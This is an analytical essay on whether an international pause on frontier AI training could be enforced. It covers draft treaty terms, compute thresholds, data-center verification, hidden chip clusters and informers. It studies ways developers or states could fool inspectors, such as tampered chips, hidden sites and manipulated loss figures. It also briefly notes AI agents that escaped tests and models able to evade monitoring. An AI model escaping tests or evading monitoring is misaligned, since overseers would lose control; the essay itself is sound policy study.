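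Some leading AI laboratories have become much more willing to slow down. In 2023 they ignored a request for a six-month pause, but in 2026 two of them held back training at their own expense while their leaders asked for common rules. Governments have changed less. An agreement between American companies, backed by law, could probably delay frontier AI development by most of a year. A delay of several years would also require China's participation, and each government would have to believe that racing endangers it and that the other side has slowed down.

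## What would an enforceable limit consist of?

If the United States and China decided to slow down together, each would need rules, a way to check that the other was following them, and a way to respond if it wasn't. Researchers have worked out several designs, from a treaty that would stop frontier training for decades to evaluators who work inside a company and report what they find.

### A complete draft treaty

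The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a full treaty, article by article. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers knew how to do so safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would govern it through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

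The rules depend on the size of a training run:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code, give inspectors access to its data and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and agree in writing before the run starts.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

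Companies could keep running the models they already have. Nobody can recall open-weight models, so the treaty limits further training of any existing model to 10^23 FLOP.

Within 120 days, each country would have to list every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and put it in a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. Someone with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and a factory that couldn't be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly production to keep unused chips from piling up during the pause.

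### Why 16 chips?

The limit of 16 follows from the training-time formula. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need

10^24 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

or about five years, to reach the banned size. Scher and colleagues get two years, because they assume 50 percent of peak speed and less precise arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. Either way, a violator would wait years for a single model. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

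The rule is less effective against further training of existing models. The same 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months, or ten weeks on the more optimistic assumptions. A small group could therefore illegally improve a strong open-weight model without owning a cluster so large that they would have to declare it. Much of the recent progress in AI came from this kind of additional training.

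### Why proposed thresholds differ a thousandfold

Other designs set the threshold much higher or leave it open. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that proposals often use 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling, but it concentrates on how to enforce and revise a limit. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) suggests banning training runs above 10^27 FLOP and limiting how fast a finished AI may run. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2024) favours several tiers, with licences for the lower ones and a single international laboratory allowed above the highest.

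The table compares the single thresholds with those in existing laws. The last two columns assume that chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Source of the threshold | FLOP | Consequence of exceeding it | Time to reach it on 100,000 H100-equivalents | Cluster that would need five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban | 7 hours | 16 |
| Figure cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Closer scrutiny | 3 days | 160 |
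| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra safety duties | 3 days | 160 |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 | Model counts as frontier | 29 days | 1,600 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban | 290 days | 16,000 |

The thresholds differ partly because they serve different purposes. A law that only requires paperwork can apply to training runs of a size that many companies reach. Aguirre set the threshold for his proposed ban above the largest training runs known at the time, so companies could have kept scaling up for a while before reaching it. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold below the frontier because nobody knows where the danger begins and better methods will make small runs more capable. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP.

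The higher thresholds might do little now. A ban at 10^26 FLOP would have left most 2026 Claude models legal, and many of them used far less compute than that, according to 机器之心.

But a high threshold is much easier to enforce. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, governments could ignore clusters of up to 16,000 chips, because a violator using one would still need at least five years to reach the limit. At 10^24, they would have to monitor even a cluster that fits in a small room.

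### The ban on research

Scher and colleagues would also ban some research, because better methods would otherwise make ever smaller clusters dangerous. The ban would cover research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

Governments would enforce this mainly by watching people. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors could interview them, follow where they work next and place auditors in suspicious organisations. Both the secrecy and the supervision have precedents. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet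 weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

Restricting research is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. About half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, and anyone could own 16 without declaring them. AI systems can now do some of the research, so counting human researchers no longer shows how much research is possible.

The treaty allows existing models to keep running because in August 2025 they didn't seem capable of advancing AI research much. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents could do nearly half of the few-hour research tasks they were given. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once models can automate much of AI research, governments must control how people use them as well as how developers train them. They consider use much harder to check than training.

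### How inspectors would check a data center

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is, and that no chips are doing undeclared work. The second job includes searching for secret data centers, but even known data centers are hard to check.

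Inspectors would start with a registry that numbers every AI chip and records its location. They could then visit the recorded sites and count the chips. Chips could also help confirm their own location by replying to coded messages from computers at known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is nearby.

Power meters show roughly how hard the chips are working, but not what they are doing. Network measurements reveal more, because chips that train a model together normally exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Inspectors could require slow cables, which would make large-scale training impractical. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from running a finished model, since the model spends much of its training producing answers.

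Inspectors could check what a declared training run did by repeating parts of it. The developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results with the saved weights. If 5 percent of the intervals in a run were false, inspectors who repeated 60 randomly chosen intervals would have about a 5 percent chance (0.95^60) of missing every false one. Those 60 would be only a small part of a run with thousands of intervals. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might design data or code to pass such a test, and they list detecting this as an unsolved problem.

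Repeating declared work doesn't reveal undeclared work on the same chips. To detect that, inspectors have to compare the total computation the operator declares with the total the chips could have done. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100-equivalents says they run at 40 percent of peak speed but secretly runs them at 50 percent. The undeclared 10 percent of peak speed is 10^19 FLOP per second, which would exceed MIRI's limit in 28 hours and Aguirre's in more than three years. A lower limit therefore requires more exact accounting.

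Controls built into the chips could replace much of this estimation. A chip could count its own operations, keep a record that nobody can alter, or slow down unless it regularly received a new digital licence. The licence could require signatures from several governments.

### Which methods are ready?

The governments that use compute thresholds today mostly rely on what companies tell them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce a limit according to how close they are to use. Some of the results:

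| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, coarse power monitoring, export controls |
| Needs engineering | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by signal timing |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant FLOP counters, proof of what a training run did, off-switches in chips |
| Only a concept | Licences that several governments must sign before a training run can start |

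The verification methods an international treaty needs most are generally the least mature. Software can recognise AI training from power and chip activity with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers measured that accuracy with operators who weren't trying to deceive anyone. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, but they were meant for finding faults, and the chip's owner may be able to alter their readings.

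Ansari cites an estimate that building governance controls into chips would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the world's chips to have them. If work began now, the controls would become widespread sometime between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Devices outside the chips could be ready sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led by researchers at Oxford, estimates that states would need five years of serious effort before they could verify rules about computation in data centers. Its design adds monitoring equipment to existing data centers and analyses the results confidentially in a separate data center that both sides have inspected. Five years may be pessimistic, because the estimate assumes that AI methods will improve quickly and that militaries will want secrecy. But the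 effort would have to be much larger than anything governments have announced since the report was published.

Baker and colleagues think programmes that depend on people, such as whistleblowing, interviews and spying, could start first because they need no new technology. Nobody knows how many violations these would uncover. To avoid detection, a country could limit a secret project to a few loyal people or threaten workers' families.

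These methods don't have to be impossible to defeat. A government with a good laboratory could probably tamper with individual chips, but Ansari doubts it could tamper with thousands. He thinks it is enough for tampering to leave evidence, as with the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use. He worries more about a government secretly altering a chip's design before the factory makes it.

Until good verification methods exist, MIRI's treaty would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't determine. Existing technology is enough to confirm that a machine is off, so governments could enforce a limit almost immediately if they were willing to leave a large part of their data centers idle. Better verification would mostly lower the treaty's economic cost, making it easier to accept.

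### Evaluators inside the companies

A lighter design would leave training legal but let outsiders see what companies are doing. The embedded evaluators in the first step of Amodei's plan are one example. Anthropic wants them to come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would check its safety practices, report incidents, and monitor how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

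Such evaluators can ask the staff and read the plans, so they don't need to reconstruct a training run from power measurements. They could begin within months, and their work could prepare for a stricter agreement. But they can only see what the company shows them, and the company can end their access if the arrangement is voluntary.

Under the terms of METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for example, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether its conclusions depended on what was missing. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, since publishing this information could speed up the progress that the evaluators are there to monitor. But it also means that a rival company would have to trust METR's judgment without seeing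 most of the evidence behind it.

A law could give evaluators more power. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and its slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has argued for mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. An evaluator who could stop a training run would be much more like MIRI's inspectors than METR's team.

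### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

The common limits that Pachocki proposed would apply to perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The loss is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability)

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing between two equally likely pieces. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), its models' loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when they began to solve open problems in mathematics. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Each limit would set a minimum loss, since a lower loss means a better model.

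A limit based on perplexity would account for more efficient training methods, which a compute limit misses. If a company finds a method that needs a tenth of the chips, it can build a much better model without reaching a FLOP threshold, but that model will still have lower perplexity. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered perplexity a much better measure than compute, though perhaps not the right one for pacing.

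Jared Kaplan of Anthropic welcomed the data but objected to using loss alone as a limit. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which put o1 ahead of GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks companies could manipulate the number through their choice of training data or the format of the test. To make its model look worse than it is, a company could, for instance, leave out text that resembles the test and teach the model those skills later. If companies couldn't improve pretraining any further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous.

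The companies' current loss figures can't support a common limit, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' losses fall, but not the losses themselves. Evaluators could solve this by testing every company's models on the same secret text. Manipulation and the shift to reinforcement learning are more serious problems.

Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear than compute is, but most can be measured only after a company has trained the model. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but inspectors can estimate it before a training run begins. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using both kinds of measure, with a compute threshold that regulators lower whenever tests show that smaller training runs are producing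 more capable models.

### What would happen to a violator?

Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, a country that suspected another of a violation would first ask for an explanation, which the suspected country would have to give within five days. The council could then demand an inspection, more monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force to disable the equipment. They would have to state publicly what they were attacking and why, and stop once the danger was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

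States have used similar measures to try to stop nuclear programmes. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iran. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These measures delayed Iran's programme but didn't make Iran give up its nuclear ambitions permanently. An attack on a data centre would probably also only delay AI development, by a year or two, since companies can build a new one in that time and keep copies of their models elsewhere.

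The treaty is much better suited to restraining small countries than its two founders, the United States and China. Both must agree to any inspection of a suspicious site, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter on paper, because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it, but no country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The United States and China are also unlikely to bomb each other's data centers, even if the treaty permits it, because both have nuclear weapons.

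The United States and China would each stay in an agreement mainly because they knew that if one left, the other would start racing again. That gives little protection if the first to leave can quickly gain a decisive advantage, and that country would still have its chips ready for a new training run. Scher and colleagues considered a plan to destroy the world's AI chips instead, which could force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They rejected it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

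### Does the threat of sabotage already deter a race?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states can restrain each other without a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They reason that the first state to get superintelligence could dominate the others or accidentally destroy them, so its rivals have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Large data centers are vulnerable to such sabotage. If every state knows this, none should try to dominate the others through AI. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war, and argues that it already describes the situation between the great powers.

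They want states to make the threat more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, building data centers away from cities, and being more open about their projects. Much of this would also help a treaty.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, but the decisive moment in an AI project might look like any other week of research. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), question whether a state could recognise that moment or be confident that sabotage would stop the project. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that governments could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imagined one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information.

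Events since then count against the claim that the threat already deters a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang regarded the automation of AI research as the most likely route to a sudden advantage. In 2026, American companies published figures on how much of their research AI was doing, and both countries kept racing. One possible explanation is that no project has yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack. If the threat only takes effect at that point, it does not slow development in the years before, and a government that misjudged the point could start a war.

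## Could a secret project escape detection?

Sanctions, sabotage and the threat of a renewed race can deter only violations that other governments would discover. In their July 2026 study, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that a secret AI project would have to use no more than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents to escape detection if its owners made no effort to hide it.

### Why hidden chips are the weak point

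Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control every group of chips large enough to break the agreement. This gives the inspectors three jobs:

- They must stop the operators of monitored data centers from breaking the rules.
- They must track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center.
- They must find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Monitoring known chips gets more expensive as the compute needed for a violation falls, but it remains possible. Inspectors check each chip on site, and if they can't tell what a building's chips are doing, they can cut the power. New chips can still be tracked because so few companies make them, and in the worst case governments could halt production. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today. It would become easier to build if violators needed fewer or simpler chips, but it would still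 be easier to find than the small data center it supplied.

As hidden sites get smaller, the search for undeclared chips fails before other detection methods, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are far more ordinary buildings to rule out. If governments tracked new chips perfectly, they would need to search only once, when the agreement began, because the hidden stock could not grow afterwards. But it would shrink slowly, since even at the high failure rate Meta recorded, most hidden chips would still work after five years.

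Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an AI agreement and found that most of the detail concerned monitored sites.

### What a site looks like at four sizes

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so an AI data center needs a large power supply and equally large cooling equipment. The figures in the table come from Koopmanschap and Barten, except the higher power figure for the largest site, which comes from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

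| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large cooling plant | Few other buildings |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centers, plus smelters, paper mills and large hospitals |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hotels, supermarkets and cold stores |
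| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 data centers, plus millions of mid-size businesses |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling is unusually large for the building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would probably use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital roof, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

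Electricity records are less distinctive. A data center draws almost the same power day and night, unlike an office, but so do many factories and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 of these mines, some using up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, which a government running a secret project would block.

Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, and the images are affordable. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. One set covering all of China would therefore cost between $150 million and a few billion dollars, and the great powers have their own satellites anyway. But recognising a data center in the images is difficult. The Federation studied sites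 of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and warns that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no clear visual signs.

### The evidence for the 10,000-chip limit

The detection limit rests mainly on one test. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts).

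This is weak evidence for an exact limit. The largest site the program missed was well under 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be lower. A limit in this range has some independent support from engineering, since cooling towers are only economical above about 5 to 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that published research doesn't reflect.

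False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed sites. The United States has about six million commercial buildings. A detection program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 6,000 false alarms, several times the estimated number of data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. Inspectors would need other evidence to decide which buildings to visit.

The limit also depends more on electricity than on the number of chips, and newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data center in Nebraska has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. At the projected 2028 efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency of Huawei's data center at Horinger, it would hold fewer than 5,000. A secret project that relied on Chinese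 chips would therefore be easier to spot than one of equal computing power that used Nvidia's or Google's.

### Do the world's chips add up?

Governments can count chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be more reliable, because the chip supply chain is narrow and the data centers may be hard to detect.

The published accounts are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten's total of 20.2 million chips includes 15.7 million that can be traced to the company that owns them, 1.12 million that belong to Chinese companies that the data do not list separately, and 3.36 million that belong to other owners. The figures are estimates from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, based on company reports and analysts' research. They are evidently in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts all sales up to the end of 2025 at about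 20 million H100-equivalents.

Most of the "other" owners fall into known categories, which Epoch AI lists as specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own chips, national laboratories, and projects backed by governments outside the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these owners' chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

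A bound of a million chips is a hundred times the size of the site that satellites can supposedly find. It may also be out of date, because the world's stock of chips has roughly doubled since the end of 2025. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total, though it was looking only for large ones. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even when a data center is well understood, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

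Accountants would have to know the world total to within 0.05 percent to notice that 10,000 H100-equivalents were missing. Estimates based on sales revenue are far less precise than that. Chips also spend weeks or months in transit and installation. Epoch AI assumes that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025, so a chip that isn't running anywhere is not suspicious in itself. Smugglers have already removed about 660,000 H100-equivalents from the official record, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

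Governments could do much better than outside researchers because they could order Nvidia and its competitors to hand over serial numbers and delivery records, then make each buyer show where the chips went. Baker and colleagues add that a data center needs many other specialised components, and the suppliers' records could reveal a site even if its owner had obtained the chips secretly. Customs and bank records would also help. Tracing works best for chips sold after record-keeping begins, and gets harder as older chips change hands.

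### What could a hidden site train?

The table shows how long training runs would take at hidden sites of four sizes if the chips ran at 40 percent of full speed.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
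| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

A hidden site with 10,000 chips, which satellites might just miss, could break the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty more than a hundred times a year. A shipping container of chips could break it once in 290 days. Enforcing a limit that low would therefore depend almost entirely on tracking chips and on informers. The same 10,000-chip site would need eight years to break Anthony Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP once.

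In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. However, a violator who is willing to wait longer needs fewer chips. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents could already train a model with that much compute in less than ten months.

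A secret project would need to know which training methods work, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at most 400 times as many as the hidden site. They used many of these for experiments to find out which methods work. A secret project could repeat one of their smaller training runs if it had stolen or copied the methods, but it would have very little computing power left to find better ones. The hidden site would also be too small for the largest runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that within two years one run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if the trend continued.

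Some proposals limit the computing speed of an installation as well as the size of a training run. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100-equivalents) and ban anything above 10^19 (about 10,000). Inspectors could probably find most installations that broke the ban, at least if they were undisguised, but not the small ones operating without the required licence.

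### Informers against concealment

All these estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the project. A government that wanted to hide one could suppress or disguise the signals that satellites and power meters pick up, and could keep the project small and isolated. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

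The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, is more pessimistic. It estimated that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, according to a reader who quotes the result in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. This assumes China started a year before an agreement with the United States. The diverted compute would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million, and 280,000 could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 100 days. The group's median is much higher, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because its scenario takes place when the world has far more chips. Its members disagreed about these numbers and remain very uncertain.

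The people involved in a secret project may be harder to control than its heat or electricity use. Engineers, builders and suppliers all know something about the project, and any of them could talk. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible and think they could be in use within a year. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests paying informers, as American financial regulators do. Three people who exposed the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million.

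The more insiders a secret project has, the more likely it is to be exposed. If each insider has a 1 percent chance of informing in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 insiders has an 87 percent chance of exposure within the year, and one with 50 has a 40 percent chance. But in a dictatorship the chance per person can be far lower than 1 percent. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet it stayed secret for about 15 years, until an insider defected in 1989. That implies a rate of roughly one such defection per 100,000 person-years of work, or even lower. Most employees knew only their own part, and those who knew more had good reason to fear for their families. AI agents that do the work of engineers would also lower the risk of exposure by reducing the number of insiders.

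### How long did secret weapons programmes stay secret?

Nuclear inspectors have been much better at monitoring declared sites than at finding secret ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the standard inspection agreements. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under those agreements, without the inspectors noticing. The negotiators had not designed the system to find secret facilities. Some assumed intelligence agencies would do that, and many thought states would never accept inspectors who could go anywhere.

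Iraq came close to making a bomb in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Other countries learned the extent of its programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* is sceptical of the official account and draws on the work of the analysts David Albright and Mark Hibbs. They found that Western governments had leads in the 1980s but did not pursue them aggressively. A government can also miss a violation because it has reasons not to look for one.

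The failure in Iraq led to stronger agreements, which let inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice and test them for traces of nuclear material. After tips from other states, inspectors sampled three suspected sites in Iran and found uranium particles at all of them. Baker considers intelligence tips irreplaceable because inspectors have no reliable way to find secret facilities on their own. He also warns that the stronger system has hardly been tested. For 2021, inspectors still had open questions about undeclared material or activities in 60 of the 132 countries with these agreements.

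No country has acquired nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although seven tried after promising not to. North Korea left the treaty before acquiring its weapons. Inspectors had caught it understating its plutonium about a decade before it left, but diplomacy failed to stop it.

Biological weapons were harder to find because the buildings where they were made looked ordinary, as a small AI data center does. UN inspectors in Iraq had more success counting supplies. They discovered that the country had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents, and after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month, it admitted putting them into weapons. AI chips should be easier to count than bacterial nutrients, since few companies make them.

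AI is harder to inspect than nuclear programmes in two other ways. Uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, but a finished training run leaves no comparable trace outside the computers, and its owner can copy the model elsewhere within hours. Inspectors would also have less time. Nuclear programmes usually took many years to produce a bomb, so other countries could discover one late and still have a chance to stop it, but a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in a month.

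## How could governments lose the ability to restrict AI?

As training gets cheaper, smaller hidden sites become dangerous, so governments may lose the ability to enforce limits that they could enforce today. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that could cause this and considers how each would weaken an agreement like MIRI's draft treaty, which he helped write. The table merges some of these developments. The middle column gives Barnett's ratings, and the last column gives a rough judgment of the evidence.

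| Development | Could governments reverse it? | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Untracked chips spread | With difficulty | Strong for smuggling, but most chips are in large data centers |
| Chipmaking spreads to many more factories | With difficulty | Weak |
| Operators learn to fool monitoring equipment | Yes | Little testing so far |
| Training works across small, scattered sites | With difficulty | Strong for small models, weak for frontier ones |
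| Training gets cheaper | Almost impossible | Strong, but the rate is uncertain |
| A new kind of AI needs far less compute | Almost impossible | Speculative |
| A ban on research fails | With difficulty | Nobody has tried one |
| Somebody trains or publishes a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Depends on what counts as dangerous |
| An AI system spreads by itself | Almost impossible | Agents have escaped tests, but developers stopped them |
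| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty | Plausible, with few measurements |
| AI companies gain political influence | Yes | Strong for lobbying |
| States refuse inspections or won't punish violators | Yes | Strong, since no state has accepted inspections |
| More countries become AI powers, or the US and China fight | With difficulty | Weak so far |

Untracked chips could become a problem even if they remain a small share of the world's stock. If 1 percent of that stock stayed hidden and the total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the number of hidden chips would rise from about 200,000 to 2.2 million in two years. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to let inspectors into military data centers.

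His main argument is that governments can control training much more easily than use. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to monitor far smaller clusters. Deleting the model wouldn't solve this. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that no copy remains.

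Barnett's broad definition of a dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one, or that somebody could modify to do so. He thinks nobody can recognise the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to act early. That is reasonable advice for inexpensive measures such as recording where chips go, but it doesn't establish whether governments have one year left or fifteen.

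### How fast does training get cheaper?

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train today. Once better methods reduce this to 10^24, a developer could build the model without exceeding the limit in MIRI's treaty. If the compute needed falls by a factor r every year, then

years until 10^24 is enough = log(10^27 / 10^24) / log r

The computing requirement would fall a thousandfold in 6.3 years if it falls threefold a year, in 3 years if it falls tenfold and in 1.7 years if it falls sixtyfold. A single H100 running for a year at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That would be enough to meet the requirement after about ten years at the slowest of these rates and after less than three at the fastest.

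Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The lowest comes from the research summarised by Ho in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covered 2012 to 2023 and counted only pretraining. The highest comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. Scher sorted models released from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten tests, then measured how quickly the smallest training run that reached each level of performance had shrunk. The results ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16 and an average of about 60 using weights that Scher chose himself. His overall estimate is 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

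| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute | Time from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods alone, with the same data and model size | 1.6× | 14.7 years |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 6.3 years |
| All training, including better data | 10× | 3 years |
| Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 (median) | 16× | 2.5 years |
| Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 (weighted average) | 60× | 1.7 years |

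Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest figure. The tenfold figure is Epoch AI's best guess, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

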